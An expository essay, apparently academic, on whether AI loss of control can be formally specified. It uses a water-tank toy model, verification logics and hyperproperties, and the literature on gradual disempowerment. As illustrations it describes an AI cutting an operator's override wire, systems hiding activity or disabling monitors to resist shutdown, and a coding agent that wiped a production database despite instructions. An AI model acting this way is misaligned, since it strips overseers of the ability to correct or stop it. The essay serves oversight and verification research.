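# Loss of control as a property of traces and sets of traces rather than of single states

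## World models, specifications and the meaning of loss of control

In writing on artificial intelligence, loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems, or can no longer steer their effects. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener each raised this worry in the early decades of computing. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI now lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*).

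Some researchers want to rule such situations out by proof, much as engineers prove that a drone's controller keeps it inside a safe region. A proof needs an exact statement of what must not happen. The question here is whether "humans lose control" can be written as a condition on the world at one moment, which either holds then or does not, and still capture what people fear. A toy case will introduce the concepts this question depends on.

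### States, actions and traces

An AI system runs a water tank while a human operator watches. Two variables describe the setup: the water level, which is 0, 1, 2 or 3 (at 3 the tank overflows), and the operator's override button, which is either connected or disconnected. A *world state* assigns a value to every variable at one moment, so there are eight world states. At each step the AI takes one of four *actions*: fill (raise the level by one), drain (lower it by one), hold, or cut the wire to the button. The operator can press the button to cancel whatever the AI was about to do in that step, but pressing it has no effect once the wire is cut. Nobody can repair the wire.

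A *transition* is one step from a state to the next. Suppose the level is 1, the button works and the AI fills. If the operator leaves the button alone, the level goes to 2; if she presses, it stays at 1. The rules leave both possibilities open. A *world model* is the complete set of such rules, a formal description of which states can follow which, given what the AI, the humans and the rest of the world do. A *trace* (also called a trajectory or a run) is the sequence of states that one course of events passes through, for instance

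(1, connected) → (2, connected) → (2, disconnected) → (3, disconnected).

A *policy* is the rule by which the AI picks its actions, such as "fill while the level is below 2, otherwise hold". Starting from (1, connected), this policy allows infinitely many traces, one for each number of times the operator presses before she lets the water in, plus one in which she presses forever. None of them reaches level 3. "The level is below 3" is a *state predicate*, a condition that is true or false of a single state, depending only on the values of its variables. Under this policy it is also an *invariant*, since it holds in every state the tank can reach. Those states are (1, connected) and (2, connected), and neither is an overflow.

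### Guaranteed-safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed applying the approach used for the tank in the last paragraph to advanced AI. They object that current testing finds failures without showing that none remain. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its precautions within a day of its release. They argue that a quantitative guarantee needs three components: a world model; a *specification*, which formally states what the AI system must satisfy relative to that model; and a *verifier*, a procedure that proves, bounds or estimates whether the specification holds.

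The appendix of the paper puts this into symbols, in its Definition B.1. Let S be the set of world states, A the set of actions and O the set of observations the AI can receive. Write Δ(X) for the probability distributions over a set X, and P(X) for the collection of its subsets. Then:

- A policy is a function π : (O × A)\* × O → Δ(A). It takes the whole history of observations and actions, plus the latest observation, to a distribution over the next action. Π is the set of all policies.
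- A world model is a function m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)). It takes a state and an action to a set of distributions over what the AI observes next and which state comes next. M is the set of all world models.
- A specification is a function ψ : Π × M → [0, 1], which gives every pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1.
- A verifier is an algorithm V : Π × M → P([0, 1]) that computes or estimates ψ(π, m). It returns a set of numbers because it may manage only a bound.

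A system counts as guaranteed safe when V(π, m) falls within some permissible set, say the numbers from 0.999 upwards.

The world model returns a *set* of distributions mainly to allow for human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and open to inspection. They suggest that the world model instead list a range of things each person might do. The verifier must then check the specification against all of them. In the tank example, for the state (1, connected) and the action "fill", m returns two possibilities, one for each thing the operator might do, without assigning them probabilities. The proposal also asks that the world model be, where feasible, an over-approximation, which allows every behaviour the real system has and possibly more.

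The most important feature of a specification ψ for describing loss of control is that it takes a policy and an entire world model as input, rather than a single state. Together, these determine every possible trace, how probable each is, where the traces branch, and what would have followed had the AI acted otherwise, and ψ may depend on any of this. Forbidding certain states is a special case, in which ψ(π, m) is the probability of never entering a forbidden state under whatever human behaviour makes that probability lowest. Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly allow specifications to include formulas of probabilistic temporal logic (a formal language for how events unfold over time, and with what probability), causal counterfactual queries (what would have happened if something had been different) and hyperproperties (conditions on a set of traces taken together). Reward functions, the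 usual way of telling a learning system what to aim for, typically cannot express these. The one restriction is that the score ψ assigns must have a ceiling, so that a system can satisfy its specification completely and has no reason to push further.

Under their own sketch of a definition, an event causes harm if it brings about an outcome worse than some default and an alternative to the event would have led to a better one. Suppose one cellar is flooded because an AI overfilled a tank, and another is flooded by a storm that would have flooded it whatever the AI there did. The final states can agree in every variable, but only the first AI caused harm. A specification that depends on more than the present state is therefore not unusual in this framework.

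Two features of the definition matter for human control. First, its only set of actions is the AI's. Human actions are part of the set that m returns, along with the weather and everything else the modeller left open. A specification about the effects of human choices therefore needs a model that distinguishes those choices from other events, which Definition B.1 permits but does not require. Second, guarantees weaken over long periods. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a proof relative to the model supports a confidence of (1 − ε)ⁿ that the specification holds in reality. With ε at one in a thousand and n at a thousand, that is about 37 per cent, so the proof gives little assurance about slow processes.

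The framework does not determine which ψ to write down. Choosing ψ requires knowing what loss of control means, and definitions in the literature conflict.

### Four ways to define loss of control

Much of the literature treats control as something people have over an AI system, and its loss as a failure of oversight. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) collects several such definitions. The research organisation RAND describes an event in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI adequately, and unintended, possibly catastrophic consequences follow. The EU's Code of Practice describes the risk that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Uuk and colleagues also define control through an ability, but only that of developers, who have lost control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer how a system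 behaves.

These definitions can be easy to meet. Stix and colleagues mention a coding system that wiped a company's production database after it was explicitly told to change nothing. One could argue that this already meets the Code's definition, because the users had failed to direct the system reliably, but few people would say it is what Turing was worried about.

The *International AI Safety Report*, a survey by a large international group of experts, uses a stricter definition that includes a condition about recovery. Its first full edition (2025) defined control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it, and a loss-of-control scenario as one in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or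 impossible". Only the first part of this definition, that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, concerns the present. Whether recovery is impossible depends on which later states people could still bring about, and whether it is extremely costly depends on the least costly way to regain control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole scheme on the distinction between costly and impossible recovery, and treats the impossible cases as locked in indefinitely.

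Both editions also separate active from passive loss of control. In the active form, AI systems behave in ways that undermine control, for example by hiding what they do or by making themselves hard to shut down. In the passive form, people hand over important decisions and stop supervising them in any meaningful way. They may do so because the decisions are too fast or too opaque to check, because they trust the system, or because a competitor is delegating too. An active loss will often contain an event one could date, such as the moment a system disabled its monitor, but a passive loss need not. The 2026 edition concentrates on the active form, mentions the passive form in a footnote, and covers part of the subject in a separate section on human autonomy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is broader and includes the passive ceding of control,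 as well as gradual, systemic change in which AI systems gain increasing economic, cultural and governmental influence.

Stix and colleagues gave up on a single definition of loss of control and graded scenarios instead. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 concrete enough to put a dollar figure on. They graded each by severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the "harm trajectory"). This gives three degrees: deviation, which is easy to contain; bounded loss of control, which does great damage but which people can still contain, perhaps at great cost; and strict loss of control, which is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

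They grade events, though persistence at least takes in what happens afterwards. Persistence is narrower than it sounds, because it concerns only interrupting a harm trajectory, which they compare to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall without standing the fallen ones up again. A society could halt the damage, never recover its former options, and still score low. The scores also don't measure persistence separately, since both axes use the same dollar estimate, so the chart cannot show a mild but lasting loss. They also exclude human disempowerment as too uncertain. These choices are reasonable for a manual on emergency preparedness, but they leave out most slow losses of control.

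Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people who write about losing control seldom say what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are "not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a desired world state or a non-empty set of such states. An *entity* (a person, a firm, perhaps humanity) sets the goal and uses a *system* to pursue it. Formally, a function f takes a goal g and a system s to yes or no, and an entity is in control of g if it has some system s available with f(g, s) = yes. Control is thus relative to an entity and a goal. People can also lose it without any AI gaining it, because disruption alone may put their goals out of reach.

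Chin and colleagues include the clause about foregone conclusions because nobody controls the sunrise, however reliably it meets our wishes. In the tank example, under the policy "fill while the level is below 2, otherwise hold", an operator who wants level 1 can get it by pressing at every step, and she would not get it without pressing, so she controls that goal. If she skips one press, the level goes to 2 and the AI holds it there. She can no longer reach levels 0 and 1, and level 2 will stay whatever she does, so she controls nothing even though her button still works. If the policy instead drains the tank at level 2, the state is the same, (2, connected), but a press decides whether the water falls, so she has some control again. Chin and colleagues treat goals as sets of world states, but control over a goal depends on more than the values of the tank's two variables.

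### Forbidden states and the thesis against them

Safety engineers would still start by listing states to avoid, with good reason. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI a hazard analysis method that safety-critical industries have used for decades. The analyst first names the losses to prevent, then the hazards (states inside the system that can lead to those losses), and then the safety constraints (the bounds the system must stay within). Control is lost when a system with such controls ends up outside its constraints. The analysis covers a simple arrangement with one controller and leaves out systems with many AI agents or no single controller.

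In a formal guarantee, this idea becomes a list of "control lost" states that the AI system must never enter. For the tank, the list would contain the four states in which the button is disconnected. If the AI's policy were also one of the variables, the engineer could add the states in which pressing the button makes no difference. The specification is then an invariant, the most familiar kind of property to verify.

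The thesis to be tested is that three central forms of lost control cannot be defined by a list of states, each judged from the values of its variables alone. *Gradual disempowerment* is a cumulative loss of human influence through many steps, none of which need be a takeover, so it is a property of a whole course of events, or trace. *Lock-in* is a condition in which some class of futures that used to be reachable no longer is, so it depends on which traces can still follow. In the third form, outcomes stop depending on human choices, in the sense that a different choice, with all else outside human hands held fixed, would have led to the same outcome. This definition compares the trace that happened with others that did not. The thesis fails if someone can write such a list so that people have lost control in one of these ways exactly when the world is in a state on the list.

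## Properties of states, of traces, of possible futures and of sets of traces

Computer scientists who verify programs classify conditions on a system by how much of its behaviour they must examine to check them. An invariant is the simplest kind and requires examining only the reachable states, one at a time. Other conditions require examining whole traces, the possible futures at each point of a trace, or several traces together. The standard examples come from operating systems and computer security.

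### Invariants

Suppose two programs share a printer. Each has a *critical section*, a stretch of code that sends pages to the printer. If both are in their critical sections at once, the pages get mixed up. Let c₁ mean that program 1 is in its critical section, and c₂ that program 2 is in its own. The requirement that c₁ and c₂ never hold together is an invariant. In *Traces Properties*, Rival (2022) writes such a condition as a set P of states that must contain every reachable state.

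Temporal logics give such conditions a compact notation. In *linear-time temporal logic* (LTL), a formula is true or false of a single trace. LTL takes statements about a state, such as c₁, joins them with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), → (if, then) and ↔ (exactly when), and adds four operators:

- X φ: φ holds at the next step.
- F φ: φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ: φ holds now and at every later step.
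- φ U ψ: ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.

A system satisfies an LTL formula if all of its traces do. The printer requirement is G ¬(c₁ ∧ c₂).

### Trace properties

Suppose a program may read a secret file and send messages over a network, but must not send anything after it has read the file. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) use a policy of this sort as their first example in *Hyperproperties*. In LTL, the policy is G (read → X G ¬send), which means that whenever the program reads the file, it never sends anything from the next step on.

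If "read" and "send" are the only variables, no set of allowed states expresses this policy. A program that only reads complies, and so does a program that only sends, so the set would have to include both the reading state and the sending state. But then a program that reads and then sends, which the policy forbids, would never leave the set. A modeller can make the policy an invariant by adding a variable that records whether a read has occurred, but this changes what counts as a state.

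Learn TLA+'s *Temporal Properties*, a tutorial for a specification language, gives a similar example in which two servers go online and offline. At first both are online, then only the second, then both again, then only the first. The invariant that at least one server is online holds in every state. But the trace violates the requirement that some particular server stay online throughout, because each server is offline once, even though none of the four states is bad by itself.

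Clarkson and Schneider treat a trace as an infinite sequence of states (a run that ends repeats its last state forever) and a system as the set T of its traces. A *trace property* is also a set of traces, P, and the system satisfies it if T ⊆ P. Every subset of T is then also a subset of P, so removing traces from a system cannot make it violate a trace property it satisfied. A condition that can go from satisfied to violated when traces are removed is therefore not a trace property.

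### Safety and liveness

Trace properties divide further into *safety* properties, which forbid something, and *liveness* properties, which demand something. The names come from the computer scientist Leslie Lamport in 1977, and "safety" here is much narrower than in "AI safety". Alpern and Schneider defined both terms precisely in *Defining Liveness* (1985).

A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. If a trace violates it, the bad thing happens at a definite step, and nothing later can undo the violation. Formally, P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite beginning α such that no infinite continuation of α lies in P. The printer requirement and the rule against sending after reading are both safety properties. Every invariant is also a safety property, where the bad thing is reaching a forbidden state.

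A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as a program finishing or every request getting an answer. Formally, P is a liveness property if every finite sequence α of states has an infinite continuation in P. No finite observation can therefore refute it, because the good thing might still happen.

This definition allows any continuation, including ones that the system cannot produce. In the water tank example, "the override button eventually works" is a liveness property, even though nobody can repair the wire once the AI has cut it. We therefore cannot infer from a property being a liveness property that the good thing is still possible in a given system.

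Alpern and Schneider proved that any trace property splits into a safety part and a liveness part, so that a trace has the property exactly when it satisfies both. For example, in "the button stays connected until the level reaches 0", the safety part is that the button is never disconnected before the level reaches 0, and the liveness part is that the level eventually reaches 0.

To prove that any property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, let P̄ be the set of all traces whose every finite beginning is also the beginning of some trace in P. This is the smallest safety property that contains P. Let L be the set of all traces except those that are in P̄ but not in P. Then P = P̄ ∩ L, and L is a liveness property because every finite sequence α has a continuation in L. If some trace in P begins with α, that trace is in L. If none does, then no continuation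 of α is in P̄, so all of them are in L.

The division is useful because safety and liveness are proved differently. To prove safety, one looks for an invariant strong enough to exclude the bad thing. To prove liveness, one typically looks for a quantity that falls at every step and cannot fall forever.

### Possible futures

Engineers often want a system to be resettable, which means that whatever has happened so far, there is some way back to a known good state. Nobody has to ever use it. LTL cannot express this property because its formulas describe what happens on a trace, not what could have happened instead.

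*Computation tree logic* (CTL) adds two symbols for this purpose, A for "on every path from here" and E for "on some path from here". Each stands directly in front of a temporal operator. The resettability condition is then AG EF reset. AG covers every state on every path, that is, every reachable state. EF requires that some path from each of these states leads to a reset. Lecture slides by TU Graz (2024) likewise describe the formula as the possibility of reaching a certain kind of state from all reachable states. Such a condition is a *branching-time property* because it depends on how the tree of possible traces branches.

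The tank shows that AG EF reset is neither an invariant nor a trace property. Here "reset" means that the water level is 1, and the starting state is (1, connected). We again compare the policy that fills the tank to level 2 and holds it there with the one that drains it at level 2 instead.

Both policies have the same reachable states, (1, connected) and (2, connected), so any list of forbidden states rules out both policies or neither. But only the draining policy satisfies AG EF reset, because under the holding policy the level stays at 2 once it gets there.

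Under the holding policy, the level stays at 1 for some number of steps, possibly forever, and if it ever rises to 2 it remains there. The draining policy allows all of these traces, because the operator may prevent draining by pressing the button at every step once the level is 2. It also allows traces in which the level falls again. If AG EF reset were a trace property, the holding policy would have to satisfy it too, since its traces are a subset of the draining policy's. The holding policy does not satisfy it, so AG EF reset is not a trace property.

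The trace 1, 2, 2, 2, … occurs under both policies, and it is impossible to tell from the levels alone whether the operator could have let the water fall. ENS Paris-Saclay's lecture slides make a similar point with two models that satisfy the same LTL formulas, although only one of them has a path from every state where p holds to a state where q holds.

EF is a weak notion of possibility. It requires that some continuation leads to a reset, regardless of who or what causes it, so a lucky accident counts as much as a decision by the operator.

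### Noninterference

Some conditions concern the relation between traces, rather than a single trace or the futures open at a point on it. The classic case is *noninterference*, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982 as a definition of confidentiality. It requires that the actions of users with a high security clearance have no effect on what users with a low clearance observe. In *The linear-hyper-branching spectrum of temporal logics*, Finkbeiner and Rabe (2014) phrase it as a condition on pairs of runs: any two runs whose inputs differ only in the secrets must produce the same visible output.

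*Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) introduces HyperLTL, an extension of LTL that can express such conditions. A HyperLTL formula begins with names for the traces it relates, usually π, π′ and so on. The rest is an LTL formula in which every basic statement is labelled with the name of the trace it is about.

Suppose a system receives a public input l and a secret input h at the start, and then shows an output o at every step. All three are either true or false. One version of noninterference, known as *observational determinism*, takes this form in Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*:

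∀π. ∀π′. (l_π ↔ l_π′) → G (o_π ↔ o_π′)

Piece by piece, it reads as follows:

- ∀π. "For every trace π of the system"
- ∀π′. "and every trace π′ of the system (which may be the same one),"
- (l_π ↔ l_π′) "if l is true at the start of π exactly when it is true at the start of π′,"
- → "then"
- G "at every step"
- (o_π ↔ o_π′) "o is true on π exactly when it is true on π′."

The two traces advance together, so G compares the output at step 5 of π with the output at step 5 of π′. The formula does not contain the secret h, so the outputs must match even when the traces differ in h.

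A program that copies h to o violates this. It has two traces with the same public input, one where the secret and every output are true and another where they are all false. Neither trace is wrong on its own. A program that always outputs true, and so reveals nothing about the secret, could have produced the first.

Finkbeiner and Rabe use this observation to prove that observational determinism is not a trace property. They state the proof for LTL formulas, but it works for any set of traces. Suppose there were a set P such that a system satisfies observational determinism exactly when all its traces lie in P. For any trace t, a system whose only trace is t satisfies observational determinism, because t can only be compared with itself. So t must be in P, and since t could be any trace, P contains all traces. Every system would then satisfy observational determinism, including the program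 that copies its secret to the output, which is a contradiction because that program violates it.

Not every version of noninterference holds for all single-trace systems. *Noninference*, a variant from the 1990s, requires that every trace have a partner on which the secret input is switched off and everything public is the same:

∀π. ∃π′. G (¬h_π′ ∧ (l_π ↔ l_π′) ∧ (o_π ↔ o_π′))

The new symbol ∃π′ means "there is a trace π′ of the system such that". A system whose only trace has the secret switched on fails this condition because the partner trace is missing. Noninference is still not a trace property by the earlier test, because a system with both the trace and its partner satisfies the condition but fails it if the partner is removed. Clarkson and Schneider argue the same way about Goguen and Meseguer's original definition, where one trace is permissible only if another is present.

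Noninference also differs from observational determinism in having a quantifier alternation, a switch from "for every trace" to "there is a trace". Checking it therefore takes more computation. *Generalised noninterference*, which also has a quantifier alternation, requires that for any two traces there is a third that combines the secret inputs of the first with the public inputs and outputs of the second, so the output may vary at random as long as the secret does not restrict which outputs can occur.

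Rival calls the opposite of noninterference a dependence property, meaning that at least one change in the input changes the output. Like noninterference, it is not a trace property. For human control, dependence is desirable. If we treat the operator's button presses as the secret input and the water level as the output, noninterference means that pressing the button has no effect on the water level.

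### Hyperproperties and k-safety

Clarkson and Schneider coined the word *hyperproperty* in 2008 for the general class to which noninterference belongs. A trace property is a set of traces, and a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces. Since a system is a set of traces, a hyperproperty H is in effect a set of acceptable systems, and a system T satisfies H if T ∈ H. Trace properties are a special case, because each trace property P corresponds to the hyperproperty consisting of all subsets of P.

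Hyperproperties can also describe requirements other than secrecy, such as a limit on a service's average response time. If the average must be below one second in every run, the requirement is a trace property. If the average over all runs together must be below one second, it is a hyperproperty, because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the other runs are.

Safety and liveness carry over, with a finite *set* of finite traces in the place of a single finite trace. Say that a system T *extends* such a set M if every trace in M is the beginning of some trace in T. Then:

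- H is *hypersafety* if every system outside H extends some finite set M such that no system extending M is in H. M is the bad thing. Once someone has observed it, no further runs, and no continuation of the runs in M, can put it right.
- H is *k-safety* if it is hypersafety and M never needs more than k traces.
- H is *hyperliveness* if every finite set M has some extension in H.

Ordinary safety is 1-safety. Observational determinism is 2-safety, since two finite runs with the same public input and different outputs are enough to refute it. For larger k, Clarkson and Schneider imagine a system that splits a secret into k shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. Requiring that the system never reveal all k shares across all its runs is k-safety, because each share may be revealed in a different run. If the requirement covers splittings into any number of shares, it is still hypersafety,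 but it is not k-safety for any fixed k.

The attraction of k-safety is that it can be reduced to ordinary safety. If one runs k copies of the system side by side and treats their combined states as the states of one larger system, every k-safety condition on the original corresponds to an ordinary safety property of the larger system. For observational determinism, one runs two copies and checks that, if they start with the same public input, they never reach a combined state in which their outputs differ. One can then use the familiar method of looking for an invariant, although the system is larger.

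Noninference has no such reduction. It is hyperliveness, because whatever finite set of runs an observer has collected, the missing partners might be among the runs not yet observed. The condition on average response time over all runs is also hyperliveness, since enough quick runs would always bring the average down.

Clarkson and Schneider also proved that every hyperproperty is the intersection of a hypersafety property and a hyperliveness property, which is the counterpart of Alpern and Schneider's theorem. Their example is a medical records system that must keep records confidential and eventually notify patients whenever someone looks at their records. Confidentiality is the hypersafety part if it means observational determinism, and notification is the liveness part.

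### Branching and comparing

AG EF reset and observational determinism both involve more than one trace, but in different ways. To check AG EF reset at a state, one looks for a path from there to a reset and doesn't need to compare that path with any other. Checking observational determinism requires comparing two infinite traces at every step.

The path quantifiers A and E do not allow such comparisons, even in the more flexible logic CTL\*, which lets them apply to any combination of temporal operators. Clarkson and colleagues attribute this to how one path quantifier behaves after another. In a formula of the form A A φ, the first A selects a path and the second selects another, but φ is only about the second path. The first is no longer in scope, so φ cannot relate the two.

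Finkbeiner and Rabe prove that no CTL\* formula expresses observational determinism. Suppose one did. For each number i, take a system with a single trace, on which a signal appears only at step i. Each system satisfies observational determinism because it has only one trace, so the formula is true of it. There are infinitely many of these systems but only finitely many subformulas, so there must be two systems, with different numbers i and j, whose second states satisfy exactly the same subformulas. Join these two systems at their initial states. The formula is true of the joined system too, because every state that can follow the initial one satisfies the same subformulas as before. But an observer may now see the signal at step i or at step j, with no difference in public input, so observational determinism fails.

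HyperLTL has the opposite limitation. Its formulas depend only on which traces a system has, so they cannot express when one trace diverges from another. Finkbeiner and Rabe illustrate this with a program in which one process reads a secret bit, another outputs 0 and a third outputs 1, in an order set by a scheduler. If the scheduler picks the next process at each step, it can run the first process and then order the two outputs according to the secret, which reveals it. If the scheduler has to fix the whole order in advance, the outputs reveal nothing about the secret. But any order can occur with any secret in both versions, so the two sets of traces are identical, and no HyperLTL formula is true of one version and false of the other.

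Branching and comparison are thus independent of each other, which gives four combinations, each with its own logic or logics:

| | Each trace by itself | Traces compared with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Only the set of traces matters | LTL | HyperLTL |
| The points where traces part matter too | CTL, CTL\* | HyperCTL\* |

HyperCTL\*, which Clarkson and colleagues introduced together with HyperLTL, allows the quantifiers ∀π and ∃π to appear anywhere in a formula, including after a temporal operator. A quantifier in such a position ranges over the paths that start from the state the most recently named path has reached. Their example is

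∀π. X ∀π′. X (a_π ↔ a_π′)

In words, for every path π and every path π′ that starts from the state π reaches after one step, the two paths agree on a after one more step. Someone who observes a after each step may be able to infer which way the system went at the first step, but not at the second.

Whether a branching-time property is also a hyperproperty depends on how much a trace records. The two schedulers have the same traces only because the traces omit the order that the second scheduler has already fixed. Clarkson and Schneider avoid this problem by including more information in each state. If each state includes everything that the next step depends on, the set of traces determines which steps are available at every point, and therefore determines the whole tree. Branching-time properties are then hyperproperties in the broad sense that they are conditions on a set of traces. In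 HyperCTL\*, AG EF reset becomes ∀π. G ∃π′. F reset_π′, which means that from every point on every trace, some continuation, not necessarily the trace's own, contains a reset.

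## Why a single snapshot does not show gradual disempowerment

An engineer can list the four states of the water tank in which the operator's button does not work, but there is no such list for gradual disempowerment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small changes, as firms, officials and consumers follow ordinary incentives.

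### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why markets, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present. One is explicit control, which people exercise by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. The other is what they call implicit alignment, which exists because these institutions cannot run without human labour and thought. They suspect that implicit alignment matters more, and that people underrate it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

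In the economy, gradual disempowerment works through wages. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, and labour has received about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. People have money because they can do useful work, so firms make what people want. If machines do the work better and more cheaply, firms stop paying workers, and strikes lose their force. Firms that insist on human oversight fall behind those that don't. Some of the effect comes early, because people have little reason to spend years learning a skill they expect machines to take over.

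States need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Rentier states, which live off oil or similar income rather than taxes, need their citizens less, so their governments can act more independently of them. A state that taxed AI companies and automated its police would need its citizens even less, and it would have no officers who could refuse an order. In culture, ideas that ruined the communities that held them tended to disappear with them. That limit no longer applies to an ideology that AI systems can write, spread and keep alive.

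Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems can worsen disempowerment in one another as well as hold it in check. A company that grows rich by automating can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which makes further automation easier. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports everyone who has lost a wage, people come to depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes, which gives it leverage over them.

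According to the paper, all this can happen while each AI system meets its own specification. This is the paper's most awkward claim for anyone who wants a formal guarantee, because a verifier could approve every system separately and people could still lose their influence over the whole.

### Relative, absolute and effectively irreversible

In *relative disempowerment*, people stay comfortable and may even get richer, but their share of influence shrinks. Suppose the economy grows by 5 per cent a year while the share of income that goes to humans falls by 2 per cent a year. After 35 years, their share has roughly halved, but their income is 2.7 times as large. Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment in culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but whose cultures are marginal within modern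 states. In politics, elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is.

In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. For example, AI companies might outbid them for land and energy, or suppliers might stop making goods for customers with little to spend.

Living standards are therefore a poor guide to which way things are going. The paper includes a simplified model, inspired by simulations from the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Someone tracking only wages would see steady improvement early on.

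Kulveit and colleagues call the eventual loss "effectively irreversible" without formally defining the phrase. They argue that the process damages the means by which people usually correct mistakes, such as votes, strikes and protest, so recovery may become impossible. This is a claim about lock-in, because it concerns which futures remain reachable. Cumulative loss is a separate property, because a society could lose half its influence and still be able to win it back.

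### What critics dispute

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that the process would disempower everyone. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human and can have AI systems invest on their behalf. Few people would own much capital, so power would become very concentrated, but humans would still hold it. The leaders of a few states and AI companies could also ask truthful AI advisers what was likely to happen, and there would be few enough of these leaders to reach an agreement. Davidson guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power even though AI systems do what people intend are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

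Several of the paper's authors replied in the comments on Davidson's post. Kulveit argued that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that people can keep formal power after losing real influence. Britain's customs service still collects revenue in the King's name, though he has little say over it. A co-author added that people who lose their savings today can go back to work, but could not once their work had no value. Another reply was that leaders might knowingly accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a century and their AI systems then take over. Each leader who accepted would put pressure on the others to do the same.

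A different commenter pointed out that English kings lost power through distinct events, such as the execution of Charles I and the overthrow of James II, rather than by gradual drift. If people lost influence to AI systems in the same way, the process would include datable events and look more like an ordinary takeover.

Davidson also asks why people couldn't respond to the problem as it emerges, since it is gradual and powerful AI could help. David Duvenaud, another of the paper's authors, acknowledges a related point by Ryan Greenblatt and others, that AI agents loyal to one person or organisation would eventually start working on the problem themselves. How much this helps depends partly on whether anyone can tell that the problem has emerged.

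Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that every feedback loop Kulveit and colleagues describe makes things worse. He argues that real societies interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so he expects some trajectories to branch or reverse. The objection is a little too strong, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider attempts to push back, and argue that some would only shift the burden from one institution to another. Neither side measures how strong the opposing forces are.

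These disagreements are mostly about probability. A definition only requires that the process be coherent, and Davidson, who tried to build the best case for the threat, concluded that it is coherent, at least when AI systems are somewhat misaligned without seeking power. But two of the objections affect the definition. If power concentrates, humanity's total influence may stay constant while nearly everyone loses theirs, so a specification must state whose influence it protects. And if decline can reverse, a society regaining influence may pass through the same conditions as one losing it.

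### A loss of 2 per cent a year

Suppose an index of human influence is 1 today and falls by 2 per cent each year. After t years it is 0.98ᵗ, so after 35 years it is 0.49, and people have lost about half their influence.

A government agency has set an alarm to go off if the index ever drops by 3 per cent or more in a year. It never goes off, because the index falls by only 2 per cent each year. An alarm for a drop of 20 per cent within ten years would not go off either, since the index loses only 18.3 per cent in that time. For any window and threshold, a slow enough decline will never trigger the alarm but will eventually take the index as close to zero as one likes.

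Now compare this society with another, whose index starts at 0.25 (more exactly, 0.2466) and rises by 2 per cent a year:

| Year | Declining society | Recovering society |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| 35 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| 70 | 0.24 | 0.99 |

If the index is the only variable, both societies are in the same world state in year 35, so any state predicate is true of both or false of both. But people in one society have lost half their influence, and people in the other have doubled theirs. Only the first society has undergone gradual disempowerment, so we cannot identify it by listing the index values that count as disempowerment. The argument has the same form as the one about the program that must not send messages after reading a secret file.

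A condition on traces does distinguish the two. Write I(t) for the index in year t, and require that

I(t) ≥ 0.7 × I(s) for all years s < t.

In words, the index must never fall more than 30 per cent below any earlier value. The declining society violates this condition in year 18, when its index reaches 0.695, but the recovering society never does. The condition has no time window, so a larger fall violates it however slowly it happens. It is also a safety property in the narrow sense, since the first 18 years of the declining society's trace are enough on their own to prove the violation. As with the secret file, an extra variable would make this a condition on enlarged states, each of which would also record the highest index value so far.

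### Would a fixed floor be enough?

An engineer will reply that the agency set the wrong alarm, and should have used one that sounded whenever the index was below a floor, say 0.6. The index is 0.603 in year 25 and 0.591 in year 26, so this alarm would sound in year 26. A steady percentage decline, however slow, eventually crosses every positive floor it starts above. And "the index is at least 0.6" is a state predicate, exactly what the thesis rules out.

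The reply assumes several things, first that the index can be measured. If everyone could measure it, a government would be foolish not to set a floor as a safeguard. Kulveit and colleagues suggest many measurements, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the proportion of popular content that humans create, and the complexity of legislation. But they warn that many of the societal systems involved have no external reference point against which to measure alignment. They also list as an open question how to tell AI that enhances people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. Without an answer, it is unclear whether some of these measurements should raise or lower the index.

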